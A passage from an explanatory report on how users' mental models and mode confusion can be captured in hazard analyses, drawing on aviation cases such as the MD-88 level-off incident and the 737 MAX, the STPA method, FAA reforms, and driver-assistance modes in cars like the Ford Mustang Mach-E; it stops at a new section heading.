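They are less enthusiastic about including pilots from foreign airlines, as a US law now requires. Such pilots differ in training and in their willingness to admit difficulties, which makes a small test harder to interpret. The review cites research in which pilots whose first language was not English took longer to respond to malfunctions because of the technical vocabulary. These objections are sensible for someone who has to decide whether the aircraft was to blame for a crew's failure. But a hazard analyst needs to know about this variation, since those pilots will fly the aircraft too.

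A hazard analysis that describes its users correctly may not stay correct. Beggiato's drivers forgot limitations they had read about but never met, and Javaux's theory predicts that pilots will drop from their mental models conditions that are nearly always true. Both changes can happen without any change to the machine, so updating the analysis only when the design changes would miss them. In principle, the remedy is to keep collecting evidence after approval. Cardosi and colleagues recommend that the FAA explore compiling anonymized data on pilots' performance after a design is approved. A large FAA database already holds raw flight data and safety reports, but anonymizing and compiling the data might be prohibitively expensive, and existing agreements restrict how the agency can use it.

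A user's beliefs also depend on what has happened to them earlier. With a cruise control like Degani's, a description of the car's current state is the same whether or not the driver remembers setting a speed, but only a driver who has forgotten is likely to be startled when the car speeds up.

Analysts may not need to list every possible history behind a pilot's belief, because many histories lead to the same belief. Rushby needed only one variable to record whether the pilot thought the aircraft would level off, regardless of why the pilot thought so. This works well for finding a dangerous mismatch between the pilot's belief and the aircraft's behavior. Fixing the mismatch may still require the history, since a pilot who has forgotten a rule needs different help from one who never learned it.

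### Why the probabilities are missing

Airliner safety assessment relies heavily on probability. Manufacturers must show that failures with more severe consequences are less probable, an inverse relationship set out in FAA (1988) guidance. Engineers can often estimate how often a valve sticks from tests and service records. For mode confusion, they would need to know how often users hold a particular wrong belief, how often they act on it in a dangerous situation, and how often they recover.

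In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry found that there was no method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and that the existing qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, quotes this finding but suggests that better methods had probably appeared since. Five years after that report, Cardosi and colleagues concluded that there was still no valid method or source of data for reliably predicting what pilots do in actual operations. The two statements are compatible because the board was writing about assessing whether a design tolerates errors, which is easier than predicting how pilots will behave in service.

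Estimates of how quickly pilots respond depend heavily on which data the analyst chooses. Cardosi and colleagues cite simulator studies from the early 1980s in which pilots took two to three seconds to notice an urgent message, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to begin, a total of eight to eleven. Pilots took one to seven seconds to respond when an early collision-avoidance system told them to climb or descend, and less than two with a later prototype that alerted them to the other aircraft 40 seconds before the command.

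Automation surprises take longer to resolve. In a French experiment from 2015, air traffic control told pilots in a simulator to speed up and descend, and the autopilot levelled the aircraft to stop it going too fast. This caught out nine of the 16 pilots. The other seven worked out what was happening and reduced the speed, after 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added cues showing the conflict between the pilot's settings and the automation, everyone responded correctly.

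The MD-88 captain had about twelve seconds between turning the wheel and passing 5,000 feet, which was just enough time to respond by the older figures but too little by the French figure. Neither set of data fits his case well. The older studies measured responses to a message, but nothing alerted the captain to the loss of the level-off, and some of the French pilots had as little as 15 hours' experience with automated functions. An analyst could defend either number, and the two lead to opposite conclusions about the design.

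Rough estimates of human reliability can still help to rank problems when analysts are estimating a familiar action in familiar conditions. But Harrington reports that the estimates usually come from experts' opinions, and an expert who does not know that touching the wheel cancels the level-off will rate the action as safe.

### Three versions of the same system

Many people who write hazard analyses have little training in human behaviour. Harrington counts only 15 US universities with undergraduate human factors programmes registered with the field's professional society, and 22 with accredited graduate degrees. These numbers are weak evidence by themselves, since an engineer could learn the basics in a single course, but she also cites research showing that many engineering degrees do not require such a course. Engineers often assume they can recognize a confusing design without such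 training because they are human themselves.

This assumption is particularly unreliable for designers judging their own system. They know why each mode exists and what it does, so its behaviour looks natural to them. A designer who knows that altitude capture replaces the armed level-off may regard disarming the level-off as tidying up. A human factors specialist can help, provided they join the team while the design can still change. Cardosi and colleagues interviewed ten FAA staff on the boards that evaluate new aircraft and found that such specialists were a fairly recent addition. The four specialists in the group had served for two years on average.

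Leveson distinguishes three things that a phrase such as "how the autopilot works" could mean. The designer's model is what the designers think the system does. The operator's model is what the operators think it does, based on their training and experience. The actual system may match neither, because manufacturing, maintenance and later modifications can make it differ from the plans.

To find mode confusion, an analyst has to compare the operator's model with the actual system. An analyst who works only from the design documents compares it with the designer's model instead, and so can find confusion where there is none or miss confusion that exists. For example, someone who relied on the 737's operations manual would have wrongly thought Javaux's instructors mistaken about the "ALT HOLD" display. And if designers and operators share a false belief about the system, comparing their models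 will not reveal it.

Dobbe applies the distinction to AI and adds another group, the other people a system affects, who form mental models of it and adapt their behaviour to it. He also observes that operators often have good reasons to depart from designers' procedures. They may be short of time or have learned something from experience that the designers never knew. An investigator who treats every departure as an error will blame operators for many accidents and learn little about the design.

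Dobbe's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The test driver was looking at her phone, and the press concentrated on her. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. These findings support Dobbe's argument that a company shapes its operators' errors. The crash is less useful as an example of mismatched models, because nothing in his account suggests that the driver was mistaken about the car's mode. She had stopped watching the car, a problem that requires different remedies.

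Aligning the models, as Dobbe recommends, also requires finding out what each group believes. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX wrote down specific assumptions about how pilots would understand one of its systems.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS started again five seconds later. On both flights, one sensor's readings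 were far too high.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might operate when it should not. According to the NTSB, the company classified this hazard as "major" in normal flight, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification relied on assumptions that Boeing used for all its aircraft and that FAA guidance permitted. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and could counteract it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column and follow the emergency procedure they had memorized.

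Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots felt the heavier controls and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this movement, so the pilots received none of the other warnings such a fault would set off. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

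The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond with three flights, including one by another Lion Air crew in the same aircraft immediately before the accident flight. That crew countered several automatic nose-down movements, noticed the pattern and switched off the electric trim. The captain switched it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again and the crew flew on to their destination. The next crew faced more than 20 automatic movements in six minutes and countered each one, but the last few only partly. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of balance and the controls were heavy. The flight data suggest that they switched it back on before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The board concluded from preliminary accident data that the three crews responded differently and that none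 responded as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing concluded that pilots would recognize "continuous" unwanted trim as a runaway stabilizer. MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds, stopped, and moved it again after the pilot had corrected it. A pilot who expected a runaway stabilizer to keep moving might not have recognized this behaviour as one, particularly while dealing with several alarms.

The MAX accidents differed from ordinary mode confusion. They began with a false sensor reading, which even an equipment FMEA could have listed. The crews could also feel that something was wrong, unlike the Strasbourg pilots, who seem to have been content with their descent. The NTSB described a problem of recognizing a failure and choosing the right procedure among many alerts, rather than a mistaken belief about a mode. Still, the cases share an automatic action that nobody commanded and a risk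 that depended on whether the crew understood it. The analysts who assessed the MAX assumed that crews would understand the problem and respond promptly and correctly. They therefore rated the hazard as less severe, which led to less demanding safety requirements for the systems behind MCAS. When Boeing later extended MCAS to slower flight, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

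### What the FAA has changed since

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. It asked the agency to have manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures. It also asked for displays that would help crews decide what to do first.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. One section requires tests with airline pilots of varying experience, including foreign pilots. Another led to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance in force when Boeing developed the MAX. The new guidance emphasizes that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times to them. Documenting an assumption at least lets others challenge it. But the guidance is not legally binding,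 and manufacturers may show compliance with the regulations in other ways.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed the regulations in September 2024, but it is mainly about latent failures, which are faults that nobody detects when they occur. It limits the risk of a catastrophe from two failures when one could stay hidden for more than one flight. A disarmed level-off resembles a latent failure because the crew has lost a protection without knowing it. But no part has failed, so the new limit would not apply. The rule lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, none of them from the 2019 report.

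The FAA has also changed how it supervises manufacturers. According to its *Certification Reform Efforts*, it now delegates fewer responsibilities to them, has hired more staff as it expands its human factors research, and examines more of their assumptions about people, including how quickly pilots respond. This is the agency's own account, and it does not show how often the closer examination has changed a design.

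Manufacturers have produced guidance too. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's review of the MAX recommendations (GAMA, 2023) covered twelve topics, including assumptions about crews, response times and the choice of representative pilots. GAMA followed it with *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), on how to anticipate crew errors, and *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025).

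In 2024, Cardosi and colleagues recommended that the FAA give the staff who evaluate new aircraft more specific tools and keep a record of past decisions and the reasons for them. Fercho and Watson published one such tool in February 2026, an aid for judging the human factors of synthetic vision guidance systems. It should make those evaluations more consistent, but it covers only one type of equipment, whereas the NTSB had asked for methods that would work for any failure serious enough to affect safety.

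## How can users' mental models be written into a hazard analysis?

In STPA, the analyst can record what a user believes in the process model, which for a human controller is that person's mental model. The STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) sets out four steps, using an aircraft's wheel brakes as its main example. The entries below apply these steps to the "kill the capture" incident. They are illustrations based on published accounts of the incident and do not come from a real analysis of the MD-88.

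### The four steps

The analyst first lists the losses people want to avoid, and then the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is death or injury, and the hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to another. A more specific version of this hazard (H-1) is that the aircraft climbs or descends through its assigned altitude. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should name a component or a cause. "The pilot is confused about the mode" is one possible cause of H-1, not a hazard, and an analyst who listed it at this stage might overlook the other causes.

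The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The air traffic controller assigns the crew an altitude. The crew gives the autopilot an altitude, a mode and a climb rate, and the autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces. The displays show the crew the altitude, speed and mode, and the crew reports to the controller by radio.

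The analyst then lists each controller's responsibilities, what the controller needs to know to carry them out, and which feedback provides it. The MD-88's crew had to make sure the aircraft stopped climbing at 5,000 feet, so they needed to know whether the autopilot was going to level off. During the climb, the aircraft would level off if the arm window showed "ALT" or if the pitch window showed altitude capture, so the pilots had to check both windows and combine the results. An analyst could notice this weakness before considering any pilot error.

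The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst considers each of them for every command. For selecting vertical speed with the wheel, the results might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | Entry |
|---|---|
| The crew does not give it | Crew does not reduce a climb rate that is too high for the aircraft to level off at the assigned altitude |
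| The crew gives it | Crew selects vertical speed during altitude capture and does not re-arm the level-off |
| The crew gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Crew reduces the climb rate too late for the aircraft to level off |
| The crew stops it too soon or continues it too long | Not applicable, since the command has no duration |

Each entry has to state the actual condition that makes the command unsafe, never the controller's belief. For example, "crew selects vertical speed during altitude capture" is correct, but "crew selects vertical speed while wrongly believing that the level-off is armed" is not. This rule lets the analyst first find the commands that are dangerous in the actual mode and then consider what a pilot would have to believe to give them, instead of starting with every possible pair of actual and believed modes.

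Users' mental models belong in the fourth step, the loss scenarios. According to Leveson and Thomas, a controller may give an unsafe command because of a physical failure, a poor way of deciding (for a person, this includes bad procedures or training), an unsafe instruction from another controller, or a wrong process model. If the process model is wrong, the analyst has to explain why. The feedback may have been incorrect, late or missing, or the controller may have misread or ignored correct feedback.

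The analyst also writes scenarios in which a controller gives a safe command that does not take effect. "Kill the capture" arguably belongs among these too, since the captain did arm the level-off and the autopilot later disarmed it.

A common mistake is to list single causes, such as "mode display not noticed", which Leveson and Thomas say essentially reduces the analysis to an FMEA. A scenario has to connect the causes, as in this complete entry:

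| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | Crew selects vertical speed during altitude capture and does not re-arm the level-off |
| Hazard | H-1: the aircraft climbs through its assigned altitude |
| True state | Altitude capture is active and the level-off is disarmed |
| Pilot's process model | The level-off is still armed, so the aircraft will stop at the assigned altitude whatever its climb rate |
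| Feedback before the command | Both windows are correct when the pilot checks them, but the autopilot enters altitude capture as the pilot reaches for the wheel |
| Feedback after the command | The pitch window shows the mode the pilot has just selected. The only sign of the lost level-off is a blank arm window |
| Why the command seems right | Until altitude capture begins, the wheel changes only how the aircraft climbs |
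| Requirement 1 | Changing the climb rate must not cancel the level-off |
| Requirement 2 | If anything else cancels the level-off, a message must alert the crew at once |

Requirement 1 is the better of the two because it protects the aircraft whatever the pilot believes. A message might still come too late, since the crew would have only about twelve seconds to notice it, understand it and act.

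Requirement 1 is essentially Leveson and Palmer's repair. Rushby tested that repair and found further mismatches, so an analyst who adopted it would have to repeat the steps for the changed autopilot.

### Finding out what the person believed

The four steps give the analyst a place to record a belief but little help in finding one. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, argued that STPA needed more guidance on how people contribute to accidents. His extension separately considers whether information is available, whether the controller detects it, how it affects the process model, how the controller decides what to do, and how the controller does it. On the MD-88, the arm window made the information available but the captain did not detect it, so another quiet indicator probably would not have helped much.

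In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) focused on why an unsafe action may seem appropriate at the time. They applied their extension to how pilots control pitch when recovering from a stall, using scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. On that flight, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked a speed probe, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling. A pilot who had learned that the aircraft would prevent a stall, and did not realize the mode had changed, might pull the nose up too far. An analyst who records that belief may ask for a clearer sign that the protection has gone, as well as more training.

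In her 2017 thesis, *Engineering for humans*, France also showed that analysts can use the extension to compare how several designs would affect the operator's behaviour. The comparison is most useful early on, when engineers can still choose between the designs.

The handbook also contains a more detailed model of the human controller, which gives a person separate mental models of the automation, the process it controls, the environment and the other controllers. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) describes a 1990 A320 crash at Bangalore that shows why the other controllers matter. One pilot switched off his flight director during the approach and assumed that the other pilot would do the same. If both had been off, the autothrottle would have controlled the aircraft's speed. But the other pilot left his on, so when the crew selected a lower altitude, the automation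 entered open descent mode instead, which contributed to the crash.

The pilot's mistaken belief about the automation came from a mistaken belief about his colleague. An analyst who treats "the crew" as one controller, as in the MD-88 entries above, could not record that cause. Leveson and Thomas recommend grouping the pilots together at first to keep the diagram simple, so someone has to remember to separate them later.

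They also distinguish four kinds of mode: the mode of the controlled process (such as landing or cruise), the mode of the automation, which controller is in charge of the automation, and what kind of information a display shows. The window at Strasbourg had two display modes because it could show either an angle or a rate. A machine's model of the current mode can also be wrong. TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, starts up with values suitable for an aircraft on the ground, and these may be wrong if a pilot restarts it in flight.

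Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, adapted STPA to mode confusion between people and automated controllers. They use each controller's process model to look for sources of confusion and then write requirements to eliminate them. Their example is the Boeing 777 autopilot, from the aircraft type that crashed at San Francisco in 2013.

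An analyst applying this approach to that accident might write the unsafe control action as "crew does not add thrust when the speed is below target and the autothrottle is in hold". The process model would be "the autothrottle will add thrust". The feedback was correct, but "hold" names the mode without explaining what it does. A suitable requirement might be that the display make clear when nothing is controlling the speed. Bishop and colleagues' 777 analysis is an example of how to use the method, so it provides little evidence of how many sources of confusion other analysts would miss.

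These extensions are easier to use for people who already know some human factors. Harrington's thesis therefore includes about 15 pages of prompts, based on human factors research, for analysts without that training. She also extended France's work beyond the operator to managers and organizations. For example, an electronic health record may do well in usability tests but become unsafe because hospital managers approve the wrong menu of laboratory tests or leave certain features switched off. A doctor who learned the system elsewhere could then have an accurate mental model of the product but be wrong about how this hospital's version works.

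Harrington tried the prompts on the US system for overseeing laboratory tests sold over the counter. For one unsafe control action, her thesis lists her scenarios and those from an earlier study, and she believes the case demonstrates that her process is effective. However, her first degree was in engineering psychology, so her success with the prompts cannot show how well they would work for the untrained analysts they are meant for.

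### Does STPA find more than older methods?

The most detailed published comparison concerns TCAS II, a version of TCAS that also tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. MITRE had drawn a fault tree of it for the FAA, with nearly 300 boxes for a single hazard, a near mid-air collision. Leveson considered it the best fault tree she had seen for a complex, software-heavy system, and chose it as a demanding test of STPA. She reported that STPA identified more inadequate control actions and explained them more fully.

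The fault tree and STPA differ partly at the point where an analyst would look for mode confusion. One branch of the fault tree ends with a pilot failing to avoid the other aircraft because of information on the traffic display. MITRE's analysts stopped there because they regarded this as a human factors problem. An analyst using STPA would go on to work out what information was missing, wrong or misleading, and why.

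The fault tree also omitted the main circumstances of the 2002 collision near Überlingen. One crew received conflicting instructions from TCAS and an air traffic controller, and followed the controller. Leveson's analysis included such a conflict, but she acknowledged that already knowing about the accident might have helped her.

There are other reasons for caution. Leveson had developed STPA, expected it to cover everything in the fault tree, and had helped certify TCAS in the early 1990s. MITRE's analysts chose to stop at human factors, but they could have added boxes for misleading displays to their fault tree. Leveson herself thought much of her analysis could be drawn as a fault tree. She attributed STPA's advantage to its list of things to look for, whereas the contents of a fault tree depend on the analyst's imagination. If she is right, MITRE might have closed much of the gap by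 using a similar list. She also used formal computer models of TCAS, which the 2018 handbook does not require, so another team following the handbook might find less.

A longer list of scenarios is not necessarily better, since some may never happen. Leveson mentioned two other ways to evaluate a method, which are to compare its results with what later happens in service and to check whether it would have identified the causes of past incidents. Both would be more convincing, but she did not have the data.

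Leveson and Thomas make the much broader claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, and cost much less. In some cases, they say, only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. Those cases would be strong evidence because they rule out hindsight. But their handbook deliberately omits references and directs readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on the method, so the claim is hard to assess from it alone.

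Montes compared STPA with the US Air Force's usual way of planning safe tests and asked professional testers how useful they found STPA. Consulting people who would have to use the method was a good idea, but Leveson supervised his thesis, as she did Harrington's, so the evidence so far comes mainly from STPA's developer and her students and colleagues. The TCAS comparison also did not count mode confusions separately. The case for using STPA to find mode confusions rests more on the fact that it has a place for the user's beliefs than on any measured advantage.

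### What an STPA can miss

Leveson and Thomas call the four ways in which a command can be unsafe "provably complete", but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances in which each applies. An analyst who does not know that altitude capture disarms the level-off has no reason to write "during altitude capture" in the table. A model checker like Rushby's could find that combination, and an STPA analyst could then explain why a pilot might act in those circumstances. The handbook lists reasons why mental models go wrong, but it describes the list as far from exhaustive and recommends working with a human factors expert.

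The number of scenarios is another difficulty. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, objects that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Only 20 conditions, each either true or false, already give

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

combinations. Harel concludes that analysts cannot list every unsafe control action in a complex system. Leveson and Thomas also think that it is hopeless to examine every possible flaw. They recommend starting from a few hazards, describing the system in broad terms and adding detail gradually. This makes the work manageable, but the analyst can still leave out the detail that matters.

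Harel also argues that STPA relies too much on what engineers can foresee during design. Components may change their behaviour in service, and people working together may come to understand the situation differently. One of his examples is a GPS unit used at Kandahar in 2001, which held the coordinates of a Taliban target. After a battery change, the unit returned to navigation mode, and its own position replaced the target's. This is a clear case of mode confusion but not a convincing objection to STPA, since the handbook warns about devices that restart with default values. Harel's argument is stronger for systems that behave in ways nobody could have described when the analysis was written.

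Harel's alternative, STPD, would have designers define a limited number of operating scenarios. The running system would check that all its parts were working to the same scenario, block commands that did not fit, and switch to a safe mode if it could not determine which scenario applied. On the MD-88, such a system might have kept the level-off armed because the crew's task was to climb to 5,000 feet. But blocking commands also limits operators' authority, a problem that contributed to the crash at Nagoya. Harel accepts that STPD makes the analysis considerably more complex and still needs formal definition and practical testing.

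The process model in an STPA entry also describes users' beliefs at only one point in time. An analyst could write one scenario for a pilot who never learned that altitude capture disarms the level-off and another for a pilot who knew it but missed the change, but the relative importance of the two would change as pilots gained experience. If engineers can't find a requirement that works whatever the pilot believes, the design's safety depends on a description of users that may go out of date.

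### Starting from tasks or interactions

Makers of medical devices often start from the user's tasks instead. IEC 62366-1, the international usability engineering standard for these devices, requires manufacturers to describe the intended users and conditions of use, then identify foreseeable use errors and the harm they could cause, and test the interface with representative users. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, whose result differs from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected, whether or not the user is at fault. Analysts usually record the results in a table called a use-related risk analysis.

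Suppose an infusion pump accepts a rate in milligrams or millilitres per hour, and each millilitre contains 10 milligrams of a drug. A nurse who enters "5", meaning milligrams, while the pump is set to millilitres will give the patient 50 milligrams an hour, ten times the intended dose. The hazard analysis table would list the task, the error, the overdose and its severity. It would also list a safeguard, such as asking the nurse to confirm the dose in milligrams, and a test of that safeguard.

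An analyst could complete this table without recording which units the nurse believed were active, and the table could then be as uninformative as an FMEA of human errors. Testers may still discover this belief in the user tests by asking nurses afterwards what they thought the pump was doing. An STPA analyst can also use scenarios to plan tests, but could finish the four steps without meeting any users.

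Like the FAA's tests with two or three crews, these tests can easily miss a rare mistake. If one nurse in 20 would make this mistake, a test with 15 nurses has a 46% chance of missing it.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, start from the interactions between a person and a machine. The analyst draws an activity diagram in which the person and the machine each repeatedly observe, orient, decide and act, with every arrow from one to the other representing an interaction. The analyst then assigns possible failure modes to each interaction from general lists, adapts them to the system, and traces their causes and effects through the diagram.

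One list covers the accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness of the machine's output. The other covers whether people use that output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it.

The paper's example is an invented AI system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. One failure mode is that the recommendation changes too often, and another is that the controller cannot understand it. Larwood and colleagues identify two possible consequences of the second failure: controllers might start to ignore the system, or they might follow it without understanding why. They also identify possible causes, such as unusual data that the system handles badly. An analyst could consider all of this before anyone has built an interface.

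The method is less suited to recording mode confusion, because neither list includes what the person believes the machine is doing. An analyst applying it to "kill the capture" might write that the pilot could not understand the autopilot's output in time. That description fits the blank arm window well, but it omits the belief that made the captain's action seem safe. Larwood and colleagues intend their method to supplement established human factors and safety analyses, where the analyst could add the belief.

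### Keeping the record current

To detect when a description of users has gone out of date, Leveson and Thomas propose that engineers write down the assumptions on which safety depends and decide how they would recognize that one was failing. They call the warning signs assumption-based leading indicators. For each indicator, engineers should record the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false. Some checks can wait for a *signpost*, an event such as a software update that makes a new check necessary.

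Where possible, engineers should prevent the assumption from failing or prepare for its failure. Leveson and Thomas call these shaping and hedging actions. On the MD-88, keeping the level-off armed would be a shaping action, and a warning that it had disarmed would be a hedging action.

The handbook's examples come from TCAS. Its designers assumed that there would be at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, which is easy enough to check. Their assumptions about pilots are harder to check. Pilots can switch TCAS to a mode that shows nearby aircraft but gives no instructions to avoid them, and the designers assumed that pilots would use this mode only during take-off or on the final approach to parallel runways. A pilot who forgot to switch back might be relying on instructions that TCAS would not give.

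Several assumptions had failed before the Überlingen collision. Two controllers were supposed to be on duty, but the Swiss control centre had for some time not followed this rule at night. The airline whose pilots followed the controller was supposed to train them to follow TCAS when the two conflicted, but it had not been doing so. According to Leveson and Thomas, checking these assumptions could have shown that the safeguards were deteriorating.

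The sample entry below is for an imagined version of the MD-88 whose display shows "NO LEVEL-OFF" when the level-off disarms and altitude capture is not active. The trials and the five-second limit are also invented.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumed user belief | Pilots who see "NO LEVEL-OFF" know that the aircraft will pass the selected altitude unless they act |
| Evidence for it | Simulator trials with newly trained and experienced crews |
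| Evidence against it | About two in five pilots in Mauro and colleagues' questionnaire could not explain a similar event, though without this message |
| How and when to check it | Search recorded flight data every month, and ask pilots to predict the aircraft's behaviour at each refresher course |
| Sign that it has failed | Crews leave the message showing for more than five seconds while approaching the selected altitude, or pilots predict that the aircraft will level off |
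| Event that triggers a review | A change to the autopilot or display, a shorter training course, or the arrival of pilots from an aircraft that behaves differently |
| Action if it has failed | Alert all crews and reconsider keeping the level-off armed |

The refresher-course questions are needed because flight data cannot show what pilots believed. An absence of warning signs is reassuring only if pilots have often been in the situation concerned. Suppose the message has appeared 300 times and crews have responded correctly every time. If the true error rate were one in 100, the chance of such a perfect record would still be

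$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so 300 successes rule out a rate much above one in 100, but not one in 200. The airline should therefore count how often the message has appeared, not how many flights it has operated.

Somebody also has to act on the warning signs. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers had judged a catalyst to be inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition and manufacture later changed, and it was involved in two explosions at the company's plants. Engineers designing a new plant still assumed it was inert, and that plant had a serious accident too. The handbook recommends deciding what to do before an assumption fails, since people tend to explain away unwelcome evidence. It also suggests assigning the monitoring to people outside the project, who are under less pressure to keep it on schedule.

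## What happens when the users are ordinary drivers?

Pilots train on each type of airliner before they fly passengers in it, and many still misunderstand its autopilot. Drivers do not have to complete similar training to use partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed but which the driver must supervise constantly. Someone can buy a car with this automation and use it on a motorway the same day.

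Cars that can both keep to the centre of a lane and adjust their speed to the traffic are now common. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) cites a study of 2023 models from manufacturers that account for 80% of US passenger vehicles, which found that 54% of the models could do both.

Drivers can easily confuse the modes of these systems. One car often has several levels of assistance that feel alike because the car keeps its own speed in all of them. The system may also drop to a lower level or switch off when lane markings fade or the road narrows, and a small icon on the instrument panel may be the main sign of the change. Most owners learn the system from the manual or by trial and error, and the manufacturer can later issue a software update that changes how it works.

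### The modes of one car

The NTSB's report covers two fatal crashes in 2024, each involving a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with the first version of Ford's BlueCruise system. The table below follows the board's description of that model, which draws on the owner's manual and information from Ford.

| Mode | What the car does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| No cruise control | Warns of a collision ahead and may brake in an emergency | Steer, control the speed and watch the road |
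| Adaptive cruise control | Keeps a set speed and a set distance from the vehicle ahead | Steer, watch the road and brake if the car does not |
| Intelligent adaptive cruise control | Does the same, but ties the set speed to the speed limit it detects, within a margin of up to 20 mph | The same, and check that the speed is right |
| BlueCruise, hands required | Steers and controls speed where lane markings are suitable, up to 113 mph | Keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, ready to take over |
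| BlueCruise, hands-free | Steers and controls speed on certain mapped motorways, up to 80 mph | Keep eyes on the road, ready to take over |

These modes can also combine. Either kind of BlueCruise can run with ordinary or intelligent cruise control, and in this version the driver could switch off automatic emergency braking without affecting BlueCruise. A car with BlueCruise engaged could therefore be in any of

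$$2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$$

combinations, and the driver's hands, the car's speed and its response to an emergency would depend on which.

Some mode changes are indirect. A driver using Ford's BlueCruise hands-free may accelerate past 80 mph only to overtake, but doing so also switches the system to a mode that requires hands on the steering wheel. The MD-88's vertical speed wheel had a similar side effect, but BlueCruise at least alerts a driver whose hands stay off the steering wheel.

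Adaptive cruise control also changes mode, in the sense used here, at 65 mph, although this change has no name. Below 65 mph, it can slow the car for a stationary vehicle if the sensors identify the vehicle as a hazard. Above 65 mph, it is designed not to slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this design because road signs and bridges might otherwise set off sudden braking. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash avoidance system but did not mention the threshold, so an owner who had read every page could still have expected the car to slow for a stopped lorry at 70 mph.

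The rules have also changed between software versions. Ford says, according to ArcaMax, that drivers with BlueCruise 1.4 or later must have emergency braking on to use the system. An owner who had learned on the first version might turn emergency braking off and then wonder why BlueCruise was unavailable. If the subscription lapses, the driver loses the hands-free mode but keeps adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The name "BlueCruise" can also be ambiguous. ArcaMax reports that drivers cannot use BlueCruise above 80 mph, but in the first version that limit applied only to the hands-free mode.

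### What researchers have seen on the road

Researchers found mode errors soon after these systems went on sale. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, an early study of drivers using Tesla's Autopilot on real roads, found mode error, complacency and too much trust in its video recordings.

Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion*, watched 21 drivers use a partially automated car in traffic on a public highway. The drivers were less engaged when the automation was on, although the researchers found no difference in reported workload or safety. They rated the technology more highly after the drive than before it. Many switched the automation off by accident because they had trouble with the physical controls. In some cases they then thought the car was still driving itself when they were responsible for steering or speed.

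Thinking the automation is on when it is off is the simplest kind of mode confusion. It is more dangerous than the opposite mistake, in which the driver will probably keep driving, because a driver who thinks the automation is on may do nothing, and on a straight road the car can still seem well controlled for several seconds. Wilson and colleagues attributed the confusion to weak cues about mode changes and the current mode. They also saw drivers get around the sensor meant to check for hands on the wheel, which is misuse rather than confusion.

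More recently, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson studied drivers of a vehicle with more than one level of automation. Some accidentally switched off Level 2 (partial driving automation). Others were confused about the mode after leaving Level 3, in which the driver can stop watching the road until the system requests a takeover. The researchers concluded that it is hard to make several modes in one system clearly distinguishable. This suggests that adding a more capable mode can make the existing ones harder to use safely.

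These studies show that mode confusion happens on real roads and help explain how, but they cannot show how often. A study of 21 drivers could easily miss a rare form of confusion.

The wider evidence is mostly about misunderstanding in general. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a British evidence review, found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities and overestimated what the systems could do. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) describes a poll of more than 1,000 transport specialists in which 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading safety problem. But a brake manufacturer paid for the poll, which measured opinions and did not separate misunderstanding from misuse.

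### What Ford found before it sold BlueCruise

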